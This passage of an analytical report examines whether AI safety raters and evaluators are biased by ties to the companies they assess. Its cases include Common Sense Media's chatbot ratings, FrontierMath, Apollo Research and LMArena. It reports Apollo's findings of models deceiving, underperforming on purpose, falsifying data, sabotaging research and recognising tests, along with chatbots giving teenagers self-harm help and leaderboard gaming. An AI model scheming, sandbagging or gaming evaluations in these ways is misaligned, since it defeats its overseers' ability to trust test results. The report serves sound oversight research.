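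The next experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents advised their own side openly. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

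Some agents received a flat fee of $9. The others received $3 plus either a payment that depended on the sale price or the chance of future business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. This matters for raters because many safeguards focus on money. An unpaid adviser resembles the flat-fee agents, who gave partisan valuations even though they gained nothing from them.

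A last experiment paid every agent the same but varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met their clients, while others first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. Knowing the client made no significant difference, and having a side was enough to produce the bias. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. Although 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, only 25% were right.

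Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, unlike real auditors, did not risk punishment for fraud. They also consider whether the agents simply wanted their private figures to match what they had said in public. If a rater has praised a product in its launch announcement, a similar wish to be consistent would do much the same damage to its rating.

Forensic experts show a similar pattern. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which 108 psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, with effects of up to 0.85 standard deviations. Most expert witnesses think they do their job objectively, said Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, in the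 Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Flawed evidence may make this bias more likely, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. If the same is true of product testing, the risk of bias is greatest when results are ambiguous.

Those auditors and experts were serving a client. A rater that tests a feature it advised on is judging how its own recommendation turned out. Psychologists study how this can skew judgment under the name "escalation bias". In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation Judgments* (Kramer and Maas, 2020), participants played managers who had advised for or against promoting an employee and then evaluated that employee's work. Those who had advised in favour gave higher ratings. Eye-tracking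 found no sign that earlier advice changed how much attention people paid to favourable evidence, so requiring testers to look at every result would probably not remove the bias.

Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2016), in *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations*, compared managers with outside graders who did not know how anyone had been hired. Students playing managers each chose one candidate from six, then graded that person, a candidate they had passed over and a third employee they had no say in hiring. All three had answered the same questions about a business case. The managers gave their own choice 35.7% of the marks they awarded to the three, while the outside graders gave that person 32.0%. When the experimenters paid managers to match the outside graders, this favouritism disappeared. But the managers now marked down the person they had rejected, giving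 them 28.5% of the marks, while the outside graders gave them 32.4%.

A company rarely takes all of an adviser's suggestions, so a rater might be too kind to the parts of a product that follow its advice and too hard on the parts that ignore it. Colleagues may not correct the error. In the basic version of the experiment, employees who had no part in the hiring favoured the manager's choice over the rejected candidate even more than the manager did. They stopped doing so when the managers' pay depended on accuracy, but Angelovski and colleagues had no good explanation for the change.

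### What an endorsement is worth

Parents can see the published rating but not the leaning behind it, so they have to decide how much to discount the rating. Suppose half of all products are safe, and an honest rater endorses 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, it endorses 45 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones, so an endorsed product has a 90% chance of being safe.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the rater is captured and endorses everything. On average, the rater then endorses 46.5 safe products (70% of 45 plus 30% of 50) and 18.5 unsafe ones (70% of 5 plus 30% of 50). An endorsed product therefore has about a 72% chance of being safe (46.5 out of 65). A bad rating still means a 90% chance that the product is unsafe, because only an honest rater gives one.

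A captured rater gives only endorsements. These carry no information, and readers cannot tell them from honest ones, so good ratings become less reliable. Bad ratings become rarer but no less reliable, because captured raters don't give them. For the same reason, people tend to believe a witness who testifies against a friend.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, derives the general formula from a model of an adviser who may secretly favour one answer. If λ is the chance that the adviser is honest and γ is the accuracy of an honest adviser's information, advice that matches the favoured answer is correct with probability (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ). With γ at 0.9, a 10% chance that the rater is captured lowers the probability that an endorsement is correct from 90% to about 83%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 63%. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe products are equally common. If only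 one product in five is safe, a product endorsed by an honest rater has a 69% chance of being safe, and a 30% chance that the rater is captured cuts that to 39%.

Endorsing everything is a far more extreme form of capture than anything in the experiments, where auditors who worked for the company still rejected its accounts about seven times in ten. Suppose instead that a rater is certain to be biased, but only enough to endorse 18% of unsafe products instead of 10%. The eight extra points are the gap between the two sets of auditors, which is only a rough guide because their cases were ambiguous by design. A product the rater endorsed would then have an 83% chance of being safe, and one it rated badly would have an 89% chance of being unsafe, so endorsements would still lose more reliability than bad ratings.

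### Silence and occasional criticism

A captured rater that praised everything would soon look foolish, so it might keep quiet about failures instead. Suppose it tests as carefully as an honest rater and publishes only the passes. Its published ratings are then as reliable as an honest rater's, but parents get no warnings about the products that failed. An honest rater would warn them about 45 of the 50 unsafe products. With a 30% chance that the rater is captured, the expected number of warnings falls to 31.5.

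Readers who knew that a product had been tested could treat a missing rating as a bad sign. Usually, though, they can't tell whether a result was shelved or nobody tested the product. If raters test only half of all products, a missing rating raises the chance that a product is unsafe from 50% to just 55%. That increase is too small to be much use as a warning, but it does mean that parents are wrong to find a missing rating reassuring.

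A captured rater is harder to detect if it occasionally criticizes products. Suppose it gives a bad rating to one product in five, chosen at random, and endorses the rest. An endorsement now means a 74% chance that the product is safe, slightly higher than when the captured rater endorsed everything, because fewer endorsements are empty. But a bad rating now means only an 84% chance of danger. It also no longer proves that the rater is honest, since about 15% of bad ratings would come from a captured rater.

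A shrewder rater would criticise products that really are unsafe and that matter little to its partner. Its bad ratings would be accurate, and readers would credit it with an independence that it lacked. Morris describes earlier models, by Sobel and by Bénabou and Laroque, in which a biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to build up a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. (Models of credit-rating agencies add a further complication, because those agencies compete for clients.)

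### When a tie makes a rater harsher

But honest raters also have reputations to protect, which can push them toward harsher ratings. In the example where a captured rater endorses everything, a single endorsement raises the estimated chance that the rater is captured from 30% to 46%. That chance rises to 81% if the product later proves unsafe, and falls to 32% if it proves safe, which is still slightly higher than before the endorsement. A bad rating reduces the chance to zero, because a captured rater would never give one.

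Morris shows that an honest adviser may give the answer that looks unbiased while believing the other one. The adviser in the model wants only good decisions, but a reputation for bias would make people ignore good advice later. If future influence matters enough, the advice carries no information, because listeners know that the adviser would have avoided the biased-looking answer anyway.

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found this behaviour in a laboratory. They divided 80 business students into consultants and clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects was better for the client and recommended one of them. The client could accept either project or reject both, which left the consultant with nothing. When clients knew that consultants earned the same from both projects, consultants recommended the worse one about 10% of the time.

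The experimenters then gave each consultant a 50% chance of earning more from project A, and did not tell clients which consultants had this incentive. When A was the better project, consultants without the incentive now recommended against it 51% of the time. Secrecy also made consultants with the incentive less honest. When A was the worse project, they recommended it 56% of the time, compared with 41% when clients knew about the incentive. Clients did not seem to realise that a recommendation against A might be suspect too.

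These consultants were students trying to make a sale, and a children's charity has better reasons to care whether its advice is true. But it could still give skewed advice, as the adviser in Morris's model does despite caring about the truth. A rater attacked for partnering with an AI company might look for faults in that company's product that it would forgive in others, and might sincerely believe it is being rigorous.

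Excessive harshness reverses the asymmetry between praise and criticism by making criticism the less reliable of the two. Suppose an honest but nervous rater gives bad ratings to half of the partner products it would otherwise have endorsed. The products it still endorses have a 90% chance of being safe, as before. Its bad ratings now cover an average of 27.5 safe products and 47.5 unsafe ones, so a badly rated product has only a 63% chance of being unsafe. Parents would avoid some safe products, and companies would learn that they gain little by taking the rater's advice.

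Outsiders probably catch ratings that are too harsh more often than ratings that are too generous. A company with a bad rating will search the tests for mistakes, as OpenAI did with the linked accounts. A company with a generous rating has no reason to complain, and the families who trust the rating cannot rerun the tests. Competitors might object, but readers would discount their objections. A harsh rating of a partner, such as the one ChatGPT for Teens received, therefore deserves more trust than praise would have. It could still come from a rater that is honest, nervous or making a show of independence, and telling these apart requires comparing many ratings, both of partners and of companies with no tie to the rater.

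## Did Common Sense Media rate its partners more kindly?

If Common Sense Media favoured its partners, their products would get milder ratings than rival products with similar faults, or a company's ratings would improve once it began to work with or fund Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media might also test a partner's competitors but not the partner. Testers without such ties would tend to report worse problems in the same product. All of these can have innocent explanations, since a partner's product may be safer. The fairest comparison is between products of the same kind that Common Sense Media rated at about the same time.

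### Three years of ratings

Common Sense Media (2023) published its first AI ratings that November, scoring ten products on a five-point scale. By August 2024 it had switched to risk levels. In the table, "none named" means that Common Sense Media's announcements about its ratings and the Institute's funders mention no tie with the product's maker. The organization has many corporate partners, so an older or smaller tie could exist.

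| Date | Product | Maker | Rating | Maker's tie at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | 3 of 5 stars | Participant in the ratings system |
| Nov 2023 | Bard | Google | 3 of 5 stars | None named |
| Aug 2024 | Claude | Anthropic | Minimal | None named |
| Aug 2024 | Gemini | Google | Low | None named |
| Aug 2024 | Perplexity | Perplexity | High | None named |
| By Aug 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Moderate | Partnership on guides, GPT selection and a teachers' course |
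| 2025 | Character.AI | Character.AI | Unacceptable | None named |
| Aug 2025 | Meta AI | Meta | Unacceptable | None named |
| Sept 2025 | Gemini Under 13; Gemini with teen protections | Google | High (both) | None named |
| Oct 2025 | ChatGPT-5 | OpenAI | High | Partnership, plus advice on parental controls |
| Oct 2025 | Sora 2 (video) | OpenAI | Unacceptable | The same |
| Nov 2025 | Chatbots used for mental health support | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Unacceptable (one shared rating) | OpenAI: the same; others: none named |
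| Winter 2025–26 | Grok | xAI | Unacceptable | None named |
| Mar 2026 | Claude | Anthropic | Moderate | None named; Institute funder by May |
| July 2026 | AI answers in Google Search | Google | Unacceptable | None named |
| Oct 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI | Unacceptable | OpenAI Foundation grant; joint ballot measure, since halted |

Google is the best company to compare with OpenAI, because it makes a similar chatbot and Common Sense Media has rated both companies repeatedly. In 2023 their chatbots got the same number of stars, although ChatGPT scored 48% for privacy and Bard 75%, according to Axios' *Common Sense's new AI ratings find more data makes AI less safe* (2023). The equal stars could have slightly favored OpenAI, which had joined the ratings system two months earlier, but privacy was only one part of the score. Khan Academy joined when OpenAI did, and its tutoring tool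 got four stars, more than ChatGPT, according to Khan Academy's *Four Stars for Khanmigo*.

Google then received better ratings than OpenAI for a while. In August 2024, seven months into the OpenAI partnership, Common Sense Media rated Gemini "low" risk in *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024). It also praised Google for being the only major company with a version for teenagers. By the following summer, its label for ChatGPT was "Moderate".

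The order changed on 5 September 2025, when Common Sense Media rated both of Google's versions for young people "High Risk", and ChatGPT had the milder label for the next seven weeks. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media*, a guide for teachers, listed the two products side by side with those ratings. ChatGPT's new rating came after the parental controls launched, so OpenAI benefited from a test that included them. ChatGPT still got "High Risk", and there is no evidence that Common Sense Media waited in order to include the controls.

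Common Sense Media rated both ChatGPT and Gemini "High Risk" but described them differently. It credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" and put its improved guardrails in the subheading. In *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), it described "fundamental design flaws" and objected that Google had adapted an adult product instead of building one for children. OpenAI had adapted an adult product too. However, OpenAI had just added several safety features, and a rater with no tie to the company might have mentioned them as warmly.

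Meta fared much worse than either company. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that Meta AI helped testers plan joint suicide and illegal drug use. The organisation also launched a petition against the product. If the report is accurate, this behaviour is enough to explain the gap between Meta's rating and ChatGPT's. But the report and the rating come from the same organisation, so the report isn't an independent check on the rating.

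### Claude and Pinterest

The rating of Anthropic's Claude looks most like favouritism. In March 2026, Common Sense Media rated Claude "Moderate", which was milder than its latest rating of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI or Grok. Less than six weeks later, it named Anthropic as a funder of the Youth AI Safety Institute. Such grants take time to arrange, so the two organisations may have been discussing money while testers were assessing Claude.

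Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives Claude high marks for handling crises. When a tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused help, Claude held firm and offered a way to call or text a crisis line without leaving the app. But a tester who had shown signs of suicidal thinking could open a new chat and get details about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story, and it warned against self-harm before explaining how to conceal scars. A strict reader could justify a rating worse than "Moderate" on those findings. The assessment also rated Claude "Low" risk for transparency and accountability while criticising Anthropic for rolling back its main safety commitment.

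There are good answers to this suspicion. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and relatively few teenagers use it, while the Institute's method gives more weight to products that reach many children. Claude had also done well before any known tie. In 2024 its rating was "minimal" risk, and Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that Common Sense Media had praised Anthropic for being clear about the chatbot's principles and limits. Claude's rating therefore got two levels worse as the grant approached. (Common Sense Media did not rate Claude separately in 2025, though Claude was among the four chatbots in the shared mental health rating.)

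Pinterest, the Institute's other corporate funder, has no AI rating. A mid-2026 copy of Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* lists reviews of Instagram's and TikTok's recommendation systems, and Pinterest also relies on recommendations. The omission fits the pattern of testing a funder's competitors but not the funder. But judging by their place in the list, those two reviews seem to predate Pinterest's grant, so the grant is unlikely to explain why Pinterest was left out at the time. The list also covers only AI assessments, and Common Sense Media reviews ordinary apps separately. If the Institute rates more social media companies and still skips Pinterest, the omission will be harder to justify.

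### The October 2026 test

The Youth AI Safety Institute had an unusually good opportunity to examine what ChatGPT for Teens changed. It had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new mode on 18 August 2026, and its testers then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. Roughly half of the 4,000 prompts were run before the launch and half after.

On the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, performance slipped on most measures:

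| Share of responses that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The gap to the 95% pass mark is much larger, since ChatGPT would have needed to give a resource on about 42 more prompts to reach it. The Institute applied that mark to each Red Line separately, and ChatGPT missed it on suicide and self-harm, impaired reality, and disordered eating. Under the Institute's rules, one such failure makes a product "Unacceptable" on the principle of keeping children safe.

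The results differed widely by topic, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its responses to the depression prompts before the launch and in 3% afterwards. The figure fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed any.

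ChatGPT's responses became about half as long but harder to read, going from an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. ChatGPT also largely stopped asking follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had taken anything. Almost all of its responses to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

To test the parental alerts on new accounts, the testers played four teenagers in crisis. One, a 14-year-old whose father was abusive, asked for a plan to end her life. Another, a 16-year-old, described purging up to twice a day. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The only alerts came from accounts that testers had used for weeks. One account produced two alerts before the launch, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and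 the second three days after it. Another produced two after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

Other safeguards were easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager could leave that mode by deleting "@study" from a message. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT did testers' homework in all 80 trials, though it usually showed a reminder about the mode first. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of such assignments.

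The Institute also reported successes. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinical reviewers thought that much of what it told teenagers in crisis was sound, and in some areas better than before. Its main failure was in connecting these teenagers to help.

The Institute could have justified a higher score for ChatGPT, a partner's product, but it chose a stricter rule. It did not count advice to tell a trusted adult as a crisis resource. If it had, ChatGPT would have scored at least 94% across the 201 prompts, close to the pass mark. The Institute's choice is more cautious, because the trusted adult may be absent or, as for the 14-year-old in the alert test, part of the danger.

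### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI said it welcomed independent evaluation but that these tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its main complaint, about the alerts, was that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls had finished activating, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

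This objection weakens the Institute's inference that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a disclosure is. Its new accounts lacked such a history, but many may also have been newly linked, and either could explain why they triggered no alerts. Accounts linked for longer than OpenAI's three-hour minimum also triggered none, which supports the Institute, but it did not publish how many there were. A cleaner test would be to link the accounts, wait a day and then have each teenager disclose a crisis for the first time.

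The objection is less reassuring to parents. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the Institute's draft, so a parent who linked an account in September had no way of knowing about the delay. A three-hour delay also cannot explain an alert that arrived after three days.

The dispute over age prediction is similar. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so a 13-year-old who registers as an adult will still get the teen mode. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days, talking about middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never switched them to the teen mode. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reported OpenAI's reply that the system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks. If so, the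 testers stopped too soon to show that the system fails, but they did show that a child can state their age and keep using the adult version for at least a week. OpenAI says such users get some extra protection in the meantime, but the Institute saw no sign of any.

OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources shown to users under 18 over the same period, but Fried's article includes no figures. Both sides could be right, because the Institute measured responses to a fixed set of prompts and OpenAI was describing what real users saw. For instance, hotlines could appear more often overall if more teenagers discussed drugs, or if ChatGPT offered them more often to people who didn't need them. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data to work out which explanation is correct.

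OpenAI confirmed that teenagers can leave the tutoring mode during Study Hours and said it had designed the feature this way after consulting teenagers and education experts. The Institute thinks that a parent who sets Study Hours expects the mode to stay on.

Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, did not soften the verdict. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Siegel recommended that teenagers not use the product. A month after publication, Siegel still described its controls as easy to bypass in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026).

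Google had made similar complaints in July, when the Institute failed the AI answers in Google Search. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports that Google called the prompts untypical and said it could not reproduce many of the results. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), Google's search features failed all five Red Lines, while ChatGPT failed three. Both got the lowest rating, so OpenAI's ties did not visibly earn it a kinder one. The ties may not have led to a harsher rating either, since the rule about Red Line failures applied to both companies.

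### What testers without ties found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group with no known tie to OpenAI, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, when Common Sense Media still rated it "Moderate". For the group's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened accounts as three 13-year-olds, with themes of mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Vilcarino (2025) reported that the researchers prepared 20 prompts for each persona and collected 1,200 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. The group classed more than half of the responses as harmful.

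Associated Press reporters reviewed over three hours of the conversations. In *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, published by PBS, they wrote that ChatGPT usually warned against risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the guardrails "a fig leaf". According to the version KPUG ran under the same title, Common Sense Media considered ChatGPT a moderate risk, safer than chatbots built to act as characters or romantic partners.

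This contrast is the best evidence that Common Sense Media was too lenient while it was OpenAI's partner. On the Institute's current scale, severe harms that occur that often would rate "Unacceptable", two levels worse than "Moderate".

However, the two organisations measured different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate chose dangerous topics and counted bad answers, while Common Sense Media's label covered the whole product, including homework and creative writing. A campaign group also has an interest in alarming results, even if it has no tie to the company. Common Sense Media was at least as generous to other chatbots at the time. It rated generative AI chatbots as a group "Moderate" in October 2024 (*Generative AI Chatbots*, 2024), and Gemini kept its "Low" rating until September 2025. If Common Sense Media underestimated ChatGPT's risks, it probably did so because its early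 tests missed dangers in chatbots generally.

Common Sense Media moved closer to the critics that autumn. Along with October's "High Risk" rating, it reported that alerts about self-harm often reached parents more than 24 hours late. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford psychiatry lab faulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as a group for missing signs of mental illness, especially in long conversations. They also said the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT since the summer, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT would have given the earlier testers fewer harmful answers by then or whether Common Sense Media's tests were gentler than theirs.

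### Why the ratings cannot settle the question

OpenAI's products have had only five ratings of their own. If bias had improved one rating in three by a single level, one or two of the five would have changed, and readers couldn't tell from the table which ones. There is also no rating of ChatGPT from before OpenAI had any tie to Common Sense Media.

The rating method has changed along with the products. Common Sense Media replaced stars with risk levels, and the Institute has since added the Red Line tests and longer simulated crises. In 2025 ChatGPT had one rating as a product and shared another for mental health support, but in 2026 the Institute combined the two kinds of testing. It says the new "Unacceptable" means the same level of risk as before, so ChatGPT's apparent fall from "High" may be due more to the combined testing than to a tougher attitude towards OpenAI. Claude was rated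 "Moderate" before this change. In the same assessment, Common Sense Media warned that Claude was not safe for mental health support, so a combined rating might have been much worse.

Researchers could check whether the partnership affected the scores by taking saved responses from several chatbots, removing the product names and giving them to reviewers who had no part in the partnership or the original tests. If these reviewers scored OpenAI's and Anthropic's products lower, relative to the others, than Common Sense Media had, that would be evidence of favouritism. No one has published such a check of these ratings, and it would not detect bias in the choice of prompts or the timing of a test. The Institute did not calculate how often its own reviewers agreed with each other on ChatGPT for Teens, so readers can't tell how much the scores depend on who gave them.

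A before-and-after comparison is more feasible for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Common Sense Media rated Claude twice before announcing Anthropic's grant. The Institute's next rating of Claude will be more informative if it uses the same Red Line tests that ChatGPT and Google Search failed.

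## What happened when other AI evaluators worked with the labs they test?

Like Common Sense Media, other organisations that test AI have worked with the companies that make it. Some have published the terms of that work or admitted what they left out because of it. Most of these organisations study what AI models can do or whether the models behave deceptively, so a skewed result is more likely to mislead researchers, investors and governments than parents.

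### A mathematics test that OpenAI owned

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, announced a benchmark called FrontierMath, a fixed set of new and very hard mathematics problems for comparing models. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. That December, OpenAI presented a model called o3 that solved just over 25%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day it unveiled o3.

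Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI supplied money and technical expertise, commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It has the solutions to 250 and gets only the questions for the other 50, called the holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, so it kept control of its conclusions. But it cannot share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, and it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

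In December Epoch AI named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. It explained both in January, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had limited what it could disclose. Epoch AI later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so withholding that fact was its own choice.

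OpenAI had given Epoch AI a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check such a promise, and the solutions are useful even to a company that keeps it. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could have used them to measure how each version of a model was doing during development, see which kinds of problem it failed and look for similar practice material elsewhere. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used the data to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure, but The Decoder reported that he could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had finished developing a holdout set and tested the model on it.

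In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The gap has innocent explanations. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI misused the solutions, but it is better evidence of Epoch AI's independence, because Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed its customer.

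The holdout set is a sensible safeguard, but with 50 problems it can reveal only a large advantage from having the solutions. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, it would have to solve about six or fewer of the 50 holdout problems (12%) for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the gap. OpenAI also has the holdout questions, and only its own restraint keeps it from hiring mathematicians to solve them.

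### Testing models while helping to train them

Apollo Research, an evaluator, tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In September 2025 it published joint research with OpenAI on a training method that significantly reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. The models' growing ability to recognise tests made the results harder to interpret. Apollo had reported on its testing of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six weeks earlier, so the testing and the joint research almost certainly overlapped.

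Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its joint work with OpenAI on the same page as its tests, although its short summaries of later OpenAI tests do not mention that work. If OpenAI uses the method in its later models, Apollo has a self-review problem, because it is partly testing whether its own research worked.

The summaries of Apollo's tests since May 2025 allow a rough comparison between OpenAI and other companies.

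| Date | Model | Maker | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early version) | Anthropic | More strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Deceptive in some scenarios |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Sometimes underperformed on purpose; often recognised tests |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Sometimes falsified data; probably incapable of catastrophic scheming |
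| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Similar to other recent models |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Low rates of deception and sabotage |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk |
| May 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | Recognised tests more often than any model before it |
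| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk |

The two record-setting bad results were for Anthropic and Meta models, and most of OpenAI's models since the joint research have done no worse than their predecessors. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would an effective training method or a run of OpenAI models that changed little between releases. The worst finding about Claude also predates the joint research and concerns an early version. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed people at sabotage tasks, which an evaluator that favoured OpenAI would be unlikely to publish.

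The standard of comparison may matter more than any bias the evaluator has. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo asked whether the risk was substantially higher than in a set of baseline models, most or all of which were made by OpenAI. Risk could rise a little with each release without any single test showing a substantial increase.

Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations because an established industry would pay its evaluators, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and will not take other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must withdraw from evaluating it. These rules all concern money, and Apollo's published rules do not cover whether researchers who helped develop a company's training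 method may then test the resulting models.

Apollo has since taken on another possible conflict of interest. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and that a separate team would build safety products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). AI labs could plausibly buy that software. Keeping the product team separate helps, but the same company profits from both teams' work.

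Apollo Research has also moved closer to OpenAI. In September 2026 it argued that tests of finished models come too late to catch some failures, and that useful outside testing requires evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. In November it announced a four-month pilot that places six of its evaluators with OpenAI, covering training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Apollo promises to publish reports, including on the limits of its access. The evaluators will learn far more than they could from outside, but they will also have colleagues at OpenAI, and later work may depend on how well the pilot goes.

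### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Companies advertise high rankings, and until 2025 few readers knew how many attempts some companies had made before choosing a model to release.

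Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company could test many versions, see their scores and publish only the one that scored highest. Even if all 27 were equally good, and chance moved each score by about 10 points either way, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points.

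The site also shared data from its contests with model makers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. They then trained a model on different amounts of this data, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% with none to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. A company that learns what LMArena's visitors ask and which answers they like can raise its model's ranking without making the model better at anything else.

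LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models a year earlier, that every provider could use it, and that submitting more versions than a rival was not unfair. It also said that it listed scores only for models the companies had released, and that the study's simulation wrongly treated all versions as equally good, even though companies improve their products by picking the best of several versions. LMArena also objected that the training experiment measured results on a related test with a fixed set of questions, not on the live leaderboard.

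Some of LMArena's defence is persuasive. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the one people prefer has probably released a better product, and new votes after the release will gradually correct a score that was high by luck. The critics also had an interest, since several worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. But the defence can fail when a company doesn't release the version people voted on, and Meta had already done this. In April 2025 it took second place with an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The released version entered at 32nd. LMArena said Meta had misread its policy, and it tightened the rules.

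LMArena offered the same testing service to every company, but this could still distort its rankings because the companies with the most models to test gained the most. Its public policy said that such tests could happen, but readers could not tell whether a score came from a company's first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

### Technology companies and the medical laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of hospitals, universities and companies, wanted independent testing for AI used in medicine. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah et al., 2024), an article in the medical journal JAMA, proposed doing this through laboratories that would test AI tools on patient data from different places and report how well they worked. Hospitals need such reports because a tool that works well in one hospital may fail in another whose patients are older or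 poorer, and few hospitals can run the tests themselves.

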